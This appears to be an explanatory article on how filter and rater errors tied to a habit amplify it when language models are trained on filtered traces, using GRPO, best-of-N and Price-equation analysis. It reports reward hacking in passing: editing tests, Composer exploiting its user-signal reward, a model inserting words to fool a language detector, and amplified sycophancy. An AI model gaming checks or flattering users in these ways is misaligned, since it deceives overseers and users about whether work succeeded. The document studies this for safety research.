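# How verifier and rater errors tied to a habit amplify it when models train on filtered traces

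## Training on filtered traces and the errors filters make

Training on filtered traces is a way to improve a language model using records of its own work. The model attempts many tasks. Developers use a judge, such as a test suite, another model or a person, to decide which attempts were good, then train the model to produce more like them. Versions of this method are now standard in training models to reason, write software and operate computers.

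When a judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt, the model trained on it learns to imitate everything in that attempt, including the failure. If the wrongly accepted attempts have nothing in particular in common, these mistakes mostly make training less effective. But if they share a behavior, such as a confident tone or an edit to the test file, training can make that behavior more frequent. *Amplification* is this increase in frequency from the model that produced the attempts to the model trained on them.

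### From attempt to training data

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *trace* as the complete record of a trial, or one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the trace, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Filters often judge only the outcome, but models trained on the filtered data learn to imitate the trace.

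Developers sample one or more traces per task, judge each one, and either train only on the accepted traces or give them more weight in training. They often repeat the process with the new model. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents for very long tasks, ran 53,000 tasks through three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands) and kept the 40,820 traces whose results passed every unit test. If each harness attempted each task once, about a quarter of the traces passed. Kimi K3 wrote the traces and a different model trained on them, so a model doesn't have to learn from its own traces.

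Repeated rounds of training can also preserve a filter's mistakes. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains an agent to operate a computer, and restarts each round of fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to keep the model from drifting. But its pool of verified traces only grows, so a bad trace that passes the filter in the first round is still in the pool in the last round.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* that a coding agent's trace can pass the tests and still contain repetitive file inspection or unstable tool use, which the trained model then imitates. They ranked 155,144 successful traces by structure alone. Models trained on the top-ranked traces did better on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, than models trained on randomly chosen or bottom-ranked ones. All the traces were successful, so the difference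 came from something that a filter for success alone does not measure.

### Four forms of filtering

Given a task, a language model assigns some probability to every trace it could write. The common forms of filtering all aim at new probabilities of the same shape:

new probability of a trace ∝ old probability × weight

The weight depends on the judge's verdict, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Filtering therefore reweights the model's own outputs, making some traces more common and others less common. It cannot by itself produce a trace that the old model would never have written.

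The simplest form is fine-tuning on accepted samples, which means training an existing model further to imitate them. Accepted traces get a weight of one and rejected traces a weight of zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states more generally that training only on positively rewarded samples fits the model to the distribution that produced them, multiplied by the reward. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call the method standard for training agents; on software tasks it means discarding the runs whose patch fails the tests. In their own variant, a second model judges each step of the failed runs, and training skips only the steps it marks as wrong. This raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed runs entirely.

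*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version for graded scores. Developers draw several answers to each prompt (successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more), score them, and keep either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Without a quota per prompt, easy tasks are overrepresented among the answers kept. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), 34 of the 100 training prompts came from a hard tier, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples.

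Best-of-N selection draws N answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the top one. Lambert uses the name only for selection at answer time, without training; a developer who fine-tunes on the winners is using the first method, with one winner per prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that an answer whose score is at quantile U among the model's own answers gets a weight of exactly N·U^(N−1). With N = 4, the best answer becomes four times as likely as before, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 25th percentile one sixteenth as likely.

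Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward also uses the rejected traces. The most common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two answers in a group of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight passes, it gets +2.65. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

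Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes an idealized case of GRPO where updates have no size limit and the model can take on any distribution. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one is exp(1/(β√(p(1−p)))) times what it was under the reference model. Here p is the share of answers accepted in the previous round and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With p = 0.25 and β = 1, the factor is about ten. The formula does not depend on whether the verdicts were correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. On a hard task, if only one answer in a group is accepted, it gets the largest push, whether it solved the task or passed because of a verifier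 error.

GRPO selects harder than fine-tuning on accepted samples, as Chaudhry's experiment shows by giving both methods the same prompts and verifier. A four-billion-parameter model started at 67.3% on held-out counting problems. One round of fine-tuning on accepted samples left it at 66.9%, while GRPO raised it to 77.8%. Three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh samples closed 3.2 points of that 10.9-point gap. The experiment used one synthetic task and one small model, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere. Given 64 attempts per problem, the model already solved 98.0% of a set of 100 problems before training, and the GRPO-trained models solved 95.7 to 96.7%. Training made the model regularly solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally, as expected if GRPO reweights the outputs a model can already produce.

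The fourth form replaces the verdict on a single answer with a preference comparison, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. A *reward model* then learns a score r for each answer, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ the logistic function. If the scores differ by one point, raters prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning trains the model toward high scores, under the same kind of penalty β. Shapira and colleagues show that the ideal result weights each answer by exp(r/β), so at β = 1, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lambert also covers, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.

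These formulas describe targets. Real training adjusts shared parameters on a finite number of samples, so it gets to the target only roughly.

### Composer and its users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs such a loop on live traffic to update its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process; Daily Dose of DS, a data-science publication, dates the description to March 2026. Cursor releases a checkpoint to users. Software in the editor turns their interactions into signals, and Cursor distills billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions into rewards. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and replaces the old version if nothing has become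 significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

The speed keeps the data *on-policy*, meaning the model being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the traces. Jackson and colleagues say stale data would make an already noisy objective harder to optimize and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Cursor had tried the approach before on Tab, its model for suggesting edits. Rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

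The argument for using real users is that a simulated coding environment reproduces the computer well but the user poorly. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both figures measure user behavior, which is also the source of the reward, and neither checks whether the code was correct. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is a big assumption, and Composer did find ways to exploit the gap between the reward and what users want.

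### Verdicts, gold labels and error rates

A *verifier* is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a trace, such as a test suite or a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. A *rater* is a person, a user signal or a judge model that scores or compares answers by impression. Composer's users count as raters, even if they only keep an edit or complain about it. According to Anthropic's guide, code-based checks are fast and reproducible but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form, while model judges are more flexible but vary from run to run and need calibration against human judgments.

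Identifying a filter's errors requires a better judgment to compare its verdicts with. The *gold label* is the best available judgment of whether a trace truly succeeded, such as a careful expert review, and it is usually too expensive to get for every trace. It also depends on how success is defined. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps, which is a success if only the answer counts and a failure if the reasoning must also be valid.

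Suppose a filter judges 1,000 traces, and the gold labels show that half of them succeeded:

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Truly failed | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The 100 failures that the filter accepted are *false positives*, and the 50 successes that it rejected are *false negatives*. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly successful traces that the filter accepts, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly failed traces that it accepts, here 100 of 500, or 20%. *Youden's J* is the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.70, and measures how much the filter's verdict depends on true success. A perfect filter has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of failed traces in the training set, which is 100 of 550, or about 18%. That share would rise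 if the model failed more often, even with the filter unchanged.

Real filters vary considerably in both kinds of error. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language model used as a checker with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If these figures are rates, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

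None of these numbers measures what the traces look like. A *habit* is a recognizable behavior present in some traces and absent from others, such as editing a test or agreeing with the user. It can be harmless, like writing an explicit answer line. Chaudhry's verifier checked for a number and did not require a format, yet after one round of fine-tuning on accepted samples, the share of answers with such a line rose from 77% to between 82% and 85%.

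Suppose a habit unrelated to success appears in 250 of the 500 successes and 250 of the 500 failures. Two filters both produce the table above, and each accepts 225 successes with the habit and 225 without. They differ only in which failures they accept. The first accepts 80 failures with the habit and 20 without, perhaps because the habit makes bad work look finished. The second accepts 20 with the habit and 80 without. The habit's share rises from 50% of all traces to 55% of those the first filter accepts (305 of 550), but falls to 45% of those the second accepts (245 of 550).

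Both filters have the same TPR, FPR and J, but training on the output of one would move a model toward the habit, and training on the output of the other would move it away. Their errors are *habit-correlated*, meaning that among traces of equal true quality, the error rate differs between those with the habit and those without it. A filter that let through 50 failures with the habit and 50 without it would make *habit-independent* errors and leave the habit at 50%. All three filters would look the same in an audit that reports only overall error rates.

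## How one round of filtering changes a habit's frequency

A habit becomes more frequent in the training data when the filter accepts a larger share of the traces that have it than of the traces that lack it. The size of the change depends on three numbers. Let q be the habit's frequency among all traces, A₁ the share of traces with the habit that the filter accepts, and A₀ the share of traces without the habit that it accepts. The mean acceptance rate is

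Ā = qA₁ + (1 − q)A₀

A fraction qA₁ of all traces both have the habit and pass, so the habit's frequency among accepted traces is q′ = qA₁/Ā. Subtracting q gives

q′ − q = q(A₁ − Ā)/Ā = q(1 − q)(A₁ − A₀)/Ā

The numerator is a covariance. Let h be 1 for a trace with the habit and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 for an accepted trace and 0 otherwise. The covariance of h and a is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, or qA₁ − qĀ, and so

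q′ − q = Cov(h, a)/Ā

The result is simpler in odds. The share of accepted traces without the habit is (1 − q)A₀/Ā, and dividing q′ by this share gives

q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × A₁/A₀

One round of filtering therefore multiplies the habit's odds by the *acceptance ratio*, A₁/A₀. Suppose a filter accepts 60% of traces with a habit and 40% of those without it. The ratio is 1.5, so a habit found in 50% of traces before filtering rises to 60%, and one found in 1% rises to about 1.5%. The rare habit grows by about half, but this adds only half a percentage point because q(1 − q) is small.

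### The same identity in evolutionary theory

Biologists know this result as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives its common form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, w is fitness (roughly, how many descendants an individual leaves), w̄ is mean fitness, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its descendants. In filtering, the individuals are traces, fitness is acceptance, and the trait is the habit. The term E(wΔz) covers every change that does not come from selection, including imperfect copying. If the new model reproduces each accepted trace's habit faithfully, Δz is zero and only the covariance term remains.

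Price meant the mathematics to apply to any kind of selection. Critics have called the equation a tautology that can mislead people into believing they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but defends it as a useful way to separate selection from everything else. He also grants that in its abstract form it lacks the information to follow a population through several rounds. The same limit applies to filtering, since q, A₁ and A₀ give the habit's frequency after one round but not the acceptance rates in the next.

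*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms too, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. It rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness on the trait. For a habit that is either present or absent, the variance is q(1 − q) and the slope is (A₁ − A₀)/Ā, so their product is the expression above.

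### Why the acceptance rates differ

A gap between A₁ and A₀ does not by itself mean that the filter makes mistakes. Let p₁ be the true success rate of traces with the habit and p₀ the true success rate of the others. The filter accepts some real successes and some failures in each group:

A₁ = p₁TPR₁ + (1 − p₁)FPR₁

A₀ = p₀TPR₀ + (1 − p₀)FPR₀

If the filter treated traces with the habit exactly as it treats others of equal quality, it would accept a share p₁TPR₀ + (1 − p₁)FPR₀ of them. Adding and subtracting that quantity in A₁ − A₀ splits the gap into three parts:

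A₁ − A₀ = (p₁ − p₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀) + p₁(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − p₁)(FPR₁ − FPR₀)

The term (p₁ − p₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀) represents selection for real success. It is the difference in success rates multiplied by Youden's J for traces without the habit. When J is positive, the term favors habits that go with success and works against those that go with failure. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure called *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage of answers that contain a given pattern, with each answer's advantage computed from the correct verdicts. A positive value means answers with the pattern tend to be better than average.

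The term p₁(TPR₁ − TPR₀) comes from uneven true positive rates, where the filter accepts successful traces more often when the habit is present. Suppose a habit has no effect on success, half of all traces succeed, and the filter accepts 10% of failures in both groups. If it accepts 90% of successes with the habit and only 60% of successes without it, the habit rises from 5% of traces before filtering to 7% after, entirely because of how the filter treats successes. Egashira and colleagues built an extreme case with a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. The model Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text.

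Uneven false positives contribute (1 − p₁)(FPR₁ − FPR₀) to A₁ − A₀. For a given gap in false-positive rates, this term is larger for habits that fail more often, because the filter has more failures to accept by mistake. It is eight times as large for a habit that fails 80% of the time as for one that fails 10% of the time.

The split uses the filter's treatment of traces without the habit as its baseline. Using its treatment of traces with the habit instead would change the sizes of the individual terms but not their sum. When several terms are large, the share of the rise attributed to false positives therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

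### Two filters with the same error rates

Take a habit that appears in 5% of traces and goes with failure: traces with it succeed 20% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. Two filters both have a TPR of 90% in each group and an overall FPR of 10%. One makes even errors, accepting 10% of failures whether or not they have the habit. The other accepts 90% of the failures with the habit and about 3.3% of those without it. For 10,000 traces, the counts are:

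| | With the habit | Without the habit |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 100 | 4,750 |
| True failures | 400 | 4,750 |
| Successes accepted by either filter | 90 | 4,275 |
| Failures accepted with even errors | 40 | 475 |
| Failures accepted with uneven errors | 360 | 155 |

Each filter accepts 4,880 traces, of which 515 are failures. With even errors, 130 of the accepted traces have the habit, and its frequency falls from 5% to about 2.7%. With uneven errors, 450 have the habit, and its frequency rises to about 9.2%.

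With even errors, A₁ is 0.26 and A₀ is 0.50, and the whole gap of −0.24 comes from selection for real success. With uneven errors, that selection still contributes about −0.26 to the gap, but false positives add about 0.69. A₁ is then 0.90, A₀ is about 0.47, and the acceptance ratio is 1.93. The filter accepts traces with the habit 90% of the time whether they succeeded or failed, so its verdict on those traces carries no information about success.

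Errors correlated with this habit amplify it only if the correlation is strong enough. With both TPRs at 90% and FPR₀ at 10%, A₀ is 0.50 and A₁ is 0.18 + 0.8 × FPR₁, so the habit grows only if FPR₁ is above 40%. At an FPR₁ of 30%, the filter accepts failures with the habit three times as often as other failures, but the habit still declines, to 4.2%. It would decline further, to 2.7%, if FPR₁ were 10%, the same as FPR₀. If the habit had no effect on success, any FPR₁ above 10% would amplify it.

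Gupta and Joshi mention a case of this sort from the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which the model did not learn to exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. They attribute this to its low conditional advantage. One such pattern is weak evidence for a threshold, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

### Independence given true success

Habit-independence concerns traces of equal true quality, so comparisons that don't control for quality can mislead. In the example with even errors, the filter accepts 10% of failures both with and without the habit. Because traces with the habit fail more often, 40 of the 130 accepted traces with it (31%) are false positives, compared with 10% of the accepted traces without it. An auditor who saw only the 31% and 10% figures might wrongly conclude that the filter is biased toward the habit.

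Egashira and colleagues call verifier error random if, given the correct verdict, it does not depend on the task or the answer. This definition is similar to habit-independence but stricter, because the error must be unrelated to every property of the answer, not just one habit. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects fractions makes systematic errors by their definition, but those errors can still be independent of whether the answer flatters the user.

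A habit can also spread because it helps the model reach correct answers. Suppose that traces in which the model rechecks its arithmetic succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. A perfect filter would raise this habit's frequency from 5% to 6.9%, and a filter with the same error rates for both groups (a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%) would raise it to 6.5%. A perfect filter could also produce the rise to 9.2% seen above if traces with the habit succeeded about 97% of the time. Frequencies before and after filtering therefore can't show whether a habit spread because it helps or because the filter's errors favor it. Distinguishing the two requires gold labels for at least a sample of the traces.

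Filtering can also raise a habit's overall frequency simply because the habit is more common on easier tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of traces accepted, and half are hard, with 20% accepted. A habit appears in 60% of traces on the easy tasks and 20% on the hard ones, and has no effect on acceptance within either kind. Its overall frequency is 40%, but it rises to 52% among accepted traces because most of them come from easy tasks. Its frequency on any single task has not changed. The Price equation separates these effects by splitting the covariance into a part between tasks and a part within tasks. Only the part within tasks reflects selection for the habit itself. A fixed quota of accepted traces per task removes the part between tasks, and GRPO mostly avoids it by comparing answers only with other answers to the same prompt.

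### Graded rewards and the strength of optimization

Many raters and reward models give a score instead of a verdict. Shapira and colleagues prove three theorems for this case, where a weight that depends on the score replaces acceptance. They treat the reward as fixed and analyze one prompt at a time, then average over prompts.

Their Theorem 1 covers reinforcement learning under the penalty β, which uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the ideal weight of exp(r/β) for an answer with reward r, the habit's frequency changes by

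q′ − q = Cov(h, exp(r/β))/Z

where Z is the mean weight over the original model's answers. This is the covariance identity with exp(r/β) in place of acceptance and Z in place of Ā. The odds of the habit are multiplied by m₁/m₀, the mean weight of answers with the habit divided by the mean weight of those without it.

Theorem 2 deals with weak optimization, meaning a large β. The weight is then close to 1 + r/β, and the change in frequency is approximately

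q′ − q ≈ q(1 − q)(r̄₁ − r̄₀)/β

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the mean rewards with and without the habit. Under weak enough optimization, the habit grows if it has the higher mean reward. A bias in the raters' comparisons is one way for it to get there.

Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result for best-of-N selection:

q′ − q = N × Cov(h, U^(N−1))

The best-of-N weight of an answer at reward quantile U is N·U^(N−1). Without ties, the mean weight is 1, so there is no need to divide by it. The proof assumes there is always a single best answer.

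As optimization gets stronger, both kinds of weight concentrate on the highest-scoring answers. The direction of the change then depends on which answers are at the very top, and those may differ from the answers that score well on average. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which every answer with the habit scores 1, while answers without it usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. Suppose that half of all answers have the habit, and that a tenth of the answers without it score 3. The mean reward is 1 with the habit and 0.3 without it, so weak optimization favors the habit. The table shows what happens as the penalty shrinks:

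| Penalty β | Mean weight with the habit | Mean weight without it | Habit's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.24 | 15% |

At β = 0.5, an answer that scores 3 gets a weight of about 403, so these answers outweigh everything else even though they are only one in twenty. The same reversal occurs in best-of-N selection. With four answers per prompt, the habit's share rises from 50% to 77%, but it falls to 44% with 16 answers and to about 4% with 64, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare answers that score 3.

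The reversal can go the other way. If flattering answers usually score below honest ones but a few score extremely high, weak optimization reduces flattery and strong optimization increases it. A developer who compared only the mean rewards would wrongly predict that strong optimization reduces flattery.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such reversals for best-of-N selection. If the chance that an answer shows the behavior never falls as the score rises, selection cannot reduce the behavior, and drawing more answers can only strengthen the effect. The counterexample fails this condition because the chance is 0% at a score of 0, 100% at a score of 1 and 0% at a score of 3.

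A pass/fail verdict has only two levels, so the direction cannot reverse in this way. Suppose training multiplies the likelihood of an accepted answer by k relative to a rejected one. The mean weights are then 1 + (k − 1)A₁ and 1 + (k − 1)A₀, and the first is larger whenever A₁ is larger than A₀. For the filter with uneven errors above, k = 10 raises the habit's frequency from 5% to 8.4%. Discarding every rejected trace, which is the limit of very large k, raises it to 9.2%.

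Shapira and colleagues also tested whether mean rewards predict in practice if agreement becomes more or less common. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, scored them with public reward models, and sorted the prompts by which group had the higher mean. They then ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. Over the range of N they tried, agreement became more common as N grew on prompts where it had the higher mean reward, and less common where correction did. The difference in means may not measure a preference for agreement alone, because they used different instructions to produce the two groups, and the reward models could have responded partly to differences in tone.

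### Changes that selection does not explain

These results give the habit's frequency in the reweighted data. Training itself can make the habit more or less frequent, which corresponds to the term E(wΔz) in the Price equation.

Africa and Mani found that this second effect can be large. They studied consistency training, in which a model learns to give similar outputs across different samples or versions of a prompt, often by training on its own selected answers. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in known ways, then applied seven such methods and measured the misbehavior again. The methods usually reduced how often models exploited flaws in the reward, but usually increased how often they agreed with users' mistakes.

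If misbehavior is equally likely at every score, selecting by score should barely change its frequency. Africa and Mani report that most of the changes they observed occurred under roughly this condition. Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the decline in the less stable kinds of misbehavior, though selection contributed to the rise in agreement. The misbehavior came from recent fine-tuning, so it may have been easier to remove than a habit learned over a long training run. Still, the filter does not cause all of the change in a habit after filtered training, and a control model trained on unfiltered traces is needed to measure how much the filter contributes.

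Selection can also fail to spread a habit that it should favor. In one set of experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen sequence of three tokens, even if the answer was wrong. A₁ was therefore 1, and the identity predicts that the sequence should spread. But sequences that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer. The likely reason is that the model wrote only four answers per problem at each step, so a rare sequence seldom appeared and could seldom be rewarded, while training on the other answers moved the model away from the kind of work in which the sequence occurred.

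## Errors unrelated to the habit and how far they only dilute

When a filter's errors are habit-independent, the terms for uneven true and false positives in the acceptance gap are zero, which leaves only selection for real success:

A₁ − A₀ = (p₁ − p₀)J

The habit's frequency therefore changes by

q′ − q = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)J/Ā

If the habit has no effect on success, p₁ equals p₀ and its expected frequency stays the same, however often the filter is wrong. If J is positive, helpful habits still spread and harmful ones still decline, but by less than under a perfect filter. With p̄ as the success rate of all traces, the change is a fraction

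Jp̄/(FPR + Jp̄)

of the change a perfect filter would cause. For a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the fraction is 80% if half of the traces succeed, but only 44% if one in ten does. The same filter dilutes selection more on hard tasks because it has more failures to accept by mistake.

False positives cause all of this dilution in fine-tuning on accepted samples. If the FPR is zero, the fraction is 1 regardless of the TPR. A filter that discards 70% of good traces at random wastes data but leaves the mix of habits among the accepted traces unchanged. Reinforcement learning also trains on the rejected traces, so false negatives do harm there too.

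### Chance drift

A neutral habit's frequency can still change by chance. Among n accepted traces, its share varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). If q is 5%, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points with 4,880 accepted traces and 2.2 points with 100.

Biologists call the same effect genetic drift, and it accumulates over generations. Suppose each new model reproduces the habit's share of its training data exactly, and each round accepts 100 traces. If a neutral habit starts at 50%, then after 20 rounds its share will still average 50% across repeated runs of the whole process, but with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Rare habits can disappear. A habit in 1% of traces is missing from 100 accepted traces 37% of the time, and a model trained to imitate those traces has no example of it.

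*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for GRPO. Each update relies on a small group of answers, so training fluctuates around its average path. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size and grow with the learning rate, and they would occur even with a perfect verifier. A change in a habit over a single training run is therefore weak evidence of selection. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps separate selection from drift, because selection tends to move the habit in the same direction each time, while the direction of drift varies.

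### When J is positive, zero or negative

To find the average path, Rad and colleagues use a mean-field analysis, which replaces each random update with its expected value. They consider one prompt at a time and sort the model's possible answers into a few recurring ways of reasoning, some correct and some incorrect. The average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With one correct and one incorrect way of reasoning, the probability w of a wrong answer follows

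dw/dt = −η(J/σ)[w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, w falls toward zero. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move. If J is negative, w rises toward one, and training makes the model worse. The size of J affects only the speed: at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier to cover the same ground. The paper's title refers to this claim that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

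A negative J also makes a filter favor any habit that is more common in failed traces, even when the filter's errors have nothing to do with the habit. The earlier habit appears in 5% of traces, and those traces succeed 20% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. A filter with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 60% raises the habit's frequency to about 5.3%.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the test verdicts at rates that depended only on whether the program was correct, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

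| J | FPR | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 updates with the accuracies still far apart, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

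At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, as the formula predicts. When only 13% of answers are correct, J/σ is about 1.6 with false negatives alone and 0.7 with false positives alone, because accepting most of the many wrong answers makes the rewards much more variable. When most answers are correct, false negatives slow learning more.

### Two limits on "rate, not fate"

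When training penalizes moving away from the reference model, noise can lower the final success rate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues extend Mroueh's idealized formula to noisy verdicts in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). The odds of a correct answer become exp(J/(β√(a(1 − a)))) times the reference model's odds, where a is the share of answers accepted in the previous round. They prove that with β fixed, the success rate settles at a strictly lower level when verdicts are noisy.

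The size of this loss depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model succeeds 25% of the time. With β = 1, repeated updates bring the success rate to about 81% if verdicts are perfect, but to 57% if the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 20%. With β = 0.2, the success rate ends above 99.9% in both cases.

A neutral habit may also become more or less common even when every verdict is correct. Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem and uses them 75% and 25% of the time. Exact reweighting, which the covariance identity assumes, would preserve those shares. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, gradient updates change them. The model samples the common method more often, so training reinforces it more often, and it eventually displaces the other. Errors slow this process as long as J is positive, and at J = 0 it stops. The analysis gives each way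 of reasoning its own adjustable score, whereas a real model's parameters affect many behaviors at once. Still, a common habit that goes with correct answers may spread while equally good alternatives become rarer, even if the filter is unbiased.

### What happens when verdicts are flipped at random

Models can learn a lot from very noisy verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, the method from which GRPO derives, and flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, so the model still made 95% of the gain. At 50% flips, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was 0.4 and the mean-field analysis predicts only slower learning.

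The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for every answer in a group. Late in training, the average validation reward was within one point of the clean run for flip rates up to 20%, about two points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at a flip rate of 20% included a loss of 2.9 points.

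They then compared four kinds of flips, each at a rate of 10%. The table gives the final validation reward, which is mainly the share of unit tests passed:

| What each flip inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

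Flipping the verifier's verdicts on single answers did more damage than flipping them for whole groups, although most settings had only one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues show that flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it. If 10% of groups are flipped, nine groups push the model in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the wrong direction, so the average push is 80% of what it would be without flips.

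Flipping individual verdicts can also create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are wrong under a pass/fail reward, inverting every verdict makes them all pass, so every advantage is still zero. But if each verdict has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer passes. If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. These errors favor no habit on average, but they add to random drift, especially on tasks the model cannot yet solve.

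The cost of single-answer flips also varies widely between models. El Mansouri and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so that noise scales the expected update by exactly J. With an FPR of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, J was 0.3 in every run, but the losses compared with clean rewards were very different:

| Model | Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Loss in points |
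|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.76% | 52.56% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.33% | 62.21% | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.93% | 34.24% | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.69% | 50.18% | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.24% | 24.87% | 27.4 |

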